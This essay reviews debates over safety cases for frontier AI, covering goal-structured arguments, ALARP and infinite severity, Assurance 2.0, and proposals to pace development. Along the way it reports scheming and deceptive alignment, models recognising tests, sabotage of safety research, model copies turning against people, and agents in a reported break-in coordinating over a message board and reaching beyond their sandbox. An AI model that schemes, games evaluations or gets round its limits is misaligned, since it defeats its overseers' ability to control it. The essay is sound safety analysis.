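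Some safety engineers and AI researchers also disagree about company culture. A 2025 paper from the AI Security Institute implied that arguments about organisation and training culture apply only to models with low capabilities. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. The warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly set aside before the Hugging Face break-in support their view.

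Practice has since moved somewhat closer to what they want. In its September guidelines, for instance, OpenAI asks for a safety case before a training run begins.

### The York argument for a frontier model

Feakins and colleagues sketch an example safety argument in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence below it. The top claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument addresses two hazardous events that threaten this claim. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well only while doing so serves them. The second is the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer argues that it has controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards, and supports each claim with data or research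 results.

The weapons example shows how they would deal with residual risk:

1. The model knows about weapons because its training data mention them. The data are too extensive for the developer to remove every mention.
2. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly.
3. To reduce what remains, the developer also trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, a technique called deliberative alignment.
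4. The risk owner decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects. Training on human ratings can make a model flatter its users, for example.

For deception, they cite work by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that used deliberative alignment to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might then accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

The sketch helps a reviewer see which control is meant to address which problem, and where one is missing. It does not establish how often the controls fail. Steps 2 and 3 both change the behaviour of the same model, so one jailbreak could defeat both. A 1% rate of scheming in tests would mean ten cases in every 1,000 similar situations, and the true rate could be higher if the model recognised some of the tests. Feakins and colleagues don't say what rate would be low enough, and they acknowledge that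 AI lacks the established standards from which engineers in other industries derive such requirements.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers define severity. *Safety Cases* counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. Safety engineers would call the faulty goals a hazard from the start and then grade the possible outcomes by severity. That approach is better for arguing that worse outcomes are rarer, because a developer who records only catastrophes has no data on how frequency falls as outcomes get worse.

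### Infinite severity

Feakins and colleagues say risk is difficult to assess when the outcome is human extinction or total disempowerment. If a release has "even a negligible chance" of causing either, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite".

If human extinction were assigned infinite severity, any positive probability of it would produce an infinite risk score. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of ending humanity would score the same as one with a 1 in a trillion chance, and reducing the probability would not improve the score unless it reached zero. Developers could not use the calculation to decide which model is safer, or whether either is acceptable.

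Feakins and colleagues say that ALARP, the British rule that a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the gain, eases this problem. A risk owner who judges that point to have come "might choose to deploy a system regardless". To test this, write the most that a company must spend on a safety measure as

C = g × Δp × L

Here Δp is how much the measure lowers the probability of disaster, L is the loss in money, and g is the ratio of cost to benefit above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. If L is infinite, so is C, however small Δp is. No cost is then grossly disproportionate, so the company has to take every measure that would help at all, including not releasing the model.

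If leaving the model unreleased also carries some chance of extinction, perhaps because a less careful company then gets ahead, both options have an infinite expected loss and the formula can't compare them. It would be sensible to ignore money and pick the option with the lower total probability of extinction, but that is a different rule from ALARP.

ALARP gives an answer once someone caps the loss. The table uses g = 10 and values each life at £1 million, as HSE did in 2001. The caps are 1,000 deaths, the present world population, and the 10^17 future people in Kent's calculation about colliders.

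| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Cap of 1,000 lives | Cap of 8 billion lives | Cap of 10^17 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £10,000 | £80 billion | £1 million trillion |
| 1 in a billion | £10 | £80 million | £1,000 trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1p | £80,000 | £1 trillion |

Counting future people multiplies the required spending by 12.5 million. Even if the cap is fixed at the present population, the required spending still depends on the probability. If experts can't agree whether a measure lowers the risk by 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, the company may have to spend £80 billion or only £80 million. ALARP therefore does not solve the problem that Feakins and colleagues describe, because the budget it produces depends on a cap, which is a value judgement, and a probability, which nobody can yet estimate.

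In British nuclear regulation, ALARP normally applies only once a risk is below an upper limit. ONR's limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, and any limit for extinction would presumably be stricter. A developer that could not show its risk was below that limit could not normally use the cost of further measures to justify a release.

The principle is still useful for cheap measures. If the loss is capped at 8 billion lives, a company should pay £50,000 for a safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in a trillion. Even people who disagree widely about the probability could agree on buying it. ALARP is therefore a reasonable way to decide which safeguards to add, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the remaining risk of extinction is acceptable.

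### What Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers leave out

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they criticize the severity estimates, the acceptance criteria and the evidence for rarity.

Bloomfield and Rushby begin with how engineers make flight control systems safe. Engineers describe the environment, decide what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that those requirements cover every hazard. They then specify the system, build it, verify that it meets the specification, and assemble everything into an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed, and that the crashes came from earlier mistakes about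 what the system had to guard against. They call the 737 MAX a typical but egregious example.

AI developers put most of their effort into testing and adjusting the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that even "guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme that aims for mathematical proofs of safety, covers only three of the eight steps. They accept that the early steps are hard for a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. They suggest working through some representative uses in detail instead of considering only the worst imaginable ones.

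**System boundaries.** Developers who draw the boundary around the algorithm leave out the people who use it, the organisation that runs it and the network that delivers it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world. Such ordinary failures use up part of the total risk people will tolerate. If the limit for a whole service is 1 in a million a year and its delivery network accounts for nine-tenths of that, the limit for the AI model is 1 in 10 million a year.

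A narrow boundary can also exclude small harms that add up. If a billion users each lost one dollar, the total would equal California's threshold for catastrophic property damage, but no single incident would come near it. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI safety commitments concentrate on extreme events and neglect unemployment, worse work and falling trust in institutions. This is a fair criticism of a framework that covers only the worst class when frequency falls steeply with severity, because small events then account for most of the expected harm.

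Like Habli, they regard the acceptable level of risk as a social question, and they add that the level varies between technologies. They report one judgement that the tolerable risk of death from driverless cars is 100 times lower than that from human drivers. A fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met such a limit. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, that would take about 130 years.

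An assurance case should state how safe the system is and how confident the assessor is in that judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the confidence needed differs by orders of magnitude between everyday and critical systems. As with the collider arguments, a small doubt matters far more when the claimed risk is tiny.

In an invented example, a flight system has a claimed failure rate of 1 in a billion hours, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 1 in a million. The average rate is then about 51 times the claimed one. To keep the average below twice the claimed rate, the assessor has to reduce that 5% chance to below about 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers can't reduce doubt this far by trying harder with everyday methods, and that random testing and red-teaming give "very low confidence".

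They recommend putting a less trusted component behind a simple guard that engineers can check thoroughly. Where possible, they also prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is far more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Keeping an AI model off the internet supports a similar argument, but only while the separation holds. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one configuration mistake was enough to end that separation.

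### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, tries to stop people from writing safety cases that merely confirm what they already believe. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer breaks the top claim into smaller claims, using only five kinds of argument step. The smaller claims should together guarantee the larger one.
2. At the bottom, the developer separates what someone measured ("the model passed these tests") from the useful claim that this supports ("the model will not sabotage our work").
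3. Anyone who doubts a claim or a step attaches a "defeater" to it, such as "the model may have recognised the tests".
4. The developer refutes the defeater with further argument and evidence. It stays on record, so that later reviewers can see that someone has already considered the point.
5. A doubt that the developer cannot refute becomes a residual risk. Assessors consider how many such doubts there are and how much risk each carries, and the developer has to eliminate all but the negligible ones.

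The case is finished when no credible new information would change the judgement. To weigh a piece of evidence E for a claim C, an assessor can use

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

which is zero when the evidence is just as likely if the claim is false. For example, suppose a model that sabotages work does so in 1 of every 100 tests it fails to recognise. If it recognises none, 1,000 clean tests are about 23,000 times as likely from a harmless model as from this one. If it recognises 99% of the tests, only about ten are informative, and the ratio drops to 1.1. The measured claim is the same in both cases, but in the second it says almost nothing about sabotage.

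Counting doubts as well as grading them helps assessors notice when many small doubts add up to a large one, which assessors using a risk matrix would miss. Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask how much harm a wrong decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. A doubt about a fault that staff can repair in an hour is therefore easier to accept than a doubt about an equally likely theft of a model.

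Assurance 2.0 still requires someone to define "negligible". If the loss is infinite, a doubt with any positive probability is not negligible, so the method has the same problem as ALARP. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that the available ways of assigning an overall probability to a case are fairly weak. The method is better for exposing bad arguments than for showing that a good argument meets a limit.

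Safety engineers disagree among themselves about how to include the opposing view. *Safety Cases* suggests that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry examined and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, recommend "counter-cases" that argue for a contrary conclusion. Their advice seems better for AI, since the developer writes the main case and has a strong interest in its conclusion.

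### Greenblatt on whether high assurance is possible in time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that companies can produce evidence that worse outcomes are rarer. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he considers AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely. If companies build it within four years, he gives them less than a 20% chance of making a successful high-assurance safety case for it.

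Greenblatt suggests a limit of 0.25% on the total existential risk that a company causes over its lifetime, and would prefer a single limit of about that size shared by the whole industry. This is generous by the standards of other industries. Spread over 25 years, it comes to 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times ONR's upper level for an accident that kills 100 people. He reaches the figure by weighing the risk against the deaths that faster progress could avert, since roughly 0.7% of the world's population dies each year and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would want a lower limit.

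Even this limit seems out of reach to him, because companies would have to protect their models from the best hackers of the most capable governments and rule out scheming. If all the evidence turned out favourably, which he thinks is about 15% likely, he might lower his estimate of the risk of scheming to around 3%. Getting to 0.25% would require a further twelvefold cut. Monitoring and restricting the model might cut the risk tenfold, which would still leave 0.3%, and he sees a 40% chance that this would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive.

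Greenblatt distinguishes between a model probably being safe and its developer knowing that it is. A developer might have an 80% chance of building a model that doesn't scheme, yet have no way to tell whether the model it built schemes. A safety case requires the developer to know that the model is safe, and an auditable one also requires the developer to explain its reasons so that outsiders can check them.

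Earlier AI systems could do some of the safety research. They would add the equivalent of six years of work before the more advanced AI arrives, on assumptions he calls quite optimistic. Five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold. Companies would first have to show that these systems were not sabotaging the research.

Greenblatt's other objection is that he doesn't expect a company to pause alone because it can't make a safety case. He thinks a more responsible company often shouldn't, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. He expects companies would probably continue even if they thought they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might stop above 50%. When he wrote, few companies had said publicly that slowing down might ever be right. Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Anthropic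 would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). But Amodei also calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", so Greenblatt's prediction that companies won't pause merely because they lack proof of safety still looks plausible.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt proposes that companies publish a review of the evidence about their current and near-future catastrophic risk. He fears that staff who set out to argue that a model is safe will look less hard for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence of risk throughout development, and that he is describing a badly made one. The two positions overlap, because Greenblatt would let a company include a safety case in its risk report for others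 to criticise. The main difference is that when the evidence is poor, a company can still use a risk report to say that the danger is high, whereas a company that can't complete a safety case has nothing to publish unless someone requires it to explain why.

### Clymer on clear thinking

Clymer, who has written some of the best-known AI safety cases, expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because writing them makes researchers think more clearly. In an email quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, he describes a failure too rare to appear in tests. One copy of a future Claude model might arrive at an argument that turns it against people, then repeat the argument to the other copies until they all turned. He concludes that developers may need to run a variety of models with uncorrelated failures, and says he would not have considered this without trying to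 write a comprehensive safety case.

This is an objection to estimating rarity by testing one copy at a time. It also shows that a safety case can be worth writing even if it fails, since Clymer learned from the gap in the argument what research to do next. The danger he describes is plausible, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face spread a plan through a shared message board.

Clymer thinks companies can already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse. For an extinction-level threat from vastly superhuman AI, he expects no such assurance until at least five years after he wrote, because people can't learn by repeatedly building such systems and being wrong about them. He does think a chain of trust could make developers more than 90% confident, and perhaps more than 95% after a couple of years of careful research. People would test a first AI system and trust it with limited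 tasks, including building and vouching for a somewhat more capable successor, which would do the same in turn.

A 95% chance of safety leaves a 5% chance of disaster, 20 times Greenblatt's limit. The chain also has to be short or very reliable. If each system has a 99% chance of vouching correctly for the next, ten handovers in a row succeed about 90% of the time, and 20 succeed about 82%. A hidden flaw in the first system could pass to all its successors, and careful checks of the later ones might not reveal it. Clymer himself says this argument would give less assurance than the danger warrants.

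He agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are more practical than safety cases for the near future. Safety cases take more work and restrict development more, and he thinks their association with slow European regulation hurts them in American politics. These objections concern how well institutions could use safety cases, not how useful they are to the researchers who write them.

### Long on where the system ends

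Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to draw wider boundaries, but it is not obvious how wide they should be. Long (2026) describes the usual method in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, drawing on his experience as a doctoral student among the York safety engineers. The designer draws the boundary around the system, which is mostly things the designer controls, and leaves the environment outside. Nobody deals with some of the risks if the boundary is too narrow, but if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for risks that no designer could control.

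Long argues that people who apply this approach to a highly capable AI immediately meet unsolved scientific problems that researchers study as "agent foundations", the theory of what an agent is and how it pursues goals. His objection comes before any estimate of severity or rarity, because a developer must first decide what system it is assessing and in what surroundings.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why it is hard to draw a boundary around the system being analysed. A boundary around one agent and its sandbox would have left out the message board, the other 1,200 or so agents and the company they attacked. Including everything the agents might reach would have meant analysing much of the internet, which OpenAI doesn't control. Unlike a valve, an agent can also extend its own reach by finding a password or persuading someone to help.

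Engineers have a partial answer. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that operators can keep a reactor within safe limits by measuring a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without modelling the core in detail. A developer could similarly limit an agent's network traffic, spending and computing power, and wouldn't need a theory of agents as long as those limits held. But an agent, unlike a reactor, may look for ways around its limits, so the developer would also have to show that it couldn't find one. For highly capable agents, that brings back much of the problem Long describes.

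### Westover on pacing AI by safety case

By late 2026, many people in the AI industry wanted to "pace" the development of the most advanced models. Under one popular proposal, a company would have to persuade outside auditors that a model would not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) agrees that development should slow down but opposes this method.

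He first objects that the acceptance criterion considers only the danger from deploying a model. Even a perfect test of that danger would miss the chance that spies steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model elsewhere. It might also stop the company too late. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes might work less well than the driver expects.

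The second objection concerns both the rarity estimate and the institution. Westover says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models. Without clear standards, they could also favour some companies over others.

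He adds a lesser concern, that the system might pause development for too long, delaying benefits or letting an adversary get ahead. Bad judgement can lead auditors both to cause such delays and to approve too much, which he also fears. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and auditors approve 70% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. They would approve 14 dangerous models and block 8 safe ones. About 16% of the approved models would be dangerous, compared with 20% before the audit, so approval would be little evidence that a model is safe.

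The first objection is weaker against the safety case Feakins and colleagues want, which begins before development and continues after release. A developer could list theft as a hazard and be required to satisfy auditors before each training run. The second objection applies just as much, because starting earlier does not give auditors a reliable way to judge the risk.

Westover would rather have simple restrictions now and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. The restrictions could bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or limit the computing power they spend on it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors verify how each company uses its computers, and that companies shift capacity from improving AI to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that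 a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

The two approaches can go together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Lifland welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but doubts that a slowdown within one country could make the risk very small. He thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

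An auditor can check a company's share of computing power far more easily than its probability of causing extinction, so a cap is harder to evade with a clever argument. But the 15% figure is not derived from any estimate of harm, and a company under the cap could still build a dangerous model, though it would take longer. Regulators who adopted the cap would gain time without learning whether the remaining risk was acceptable.
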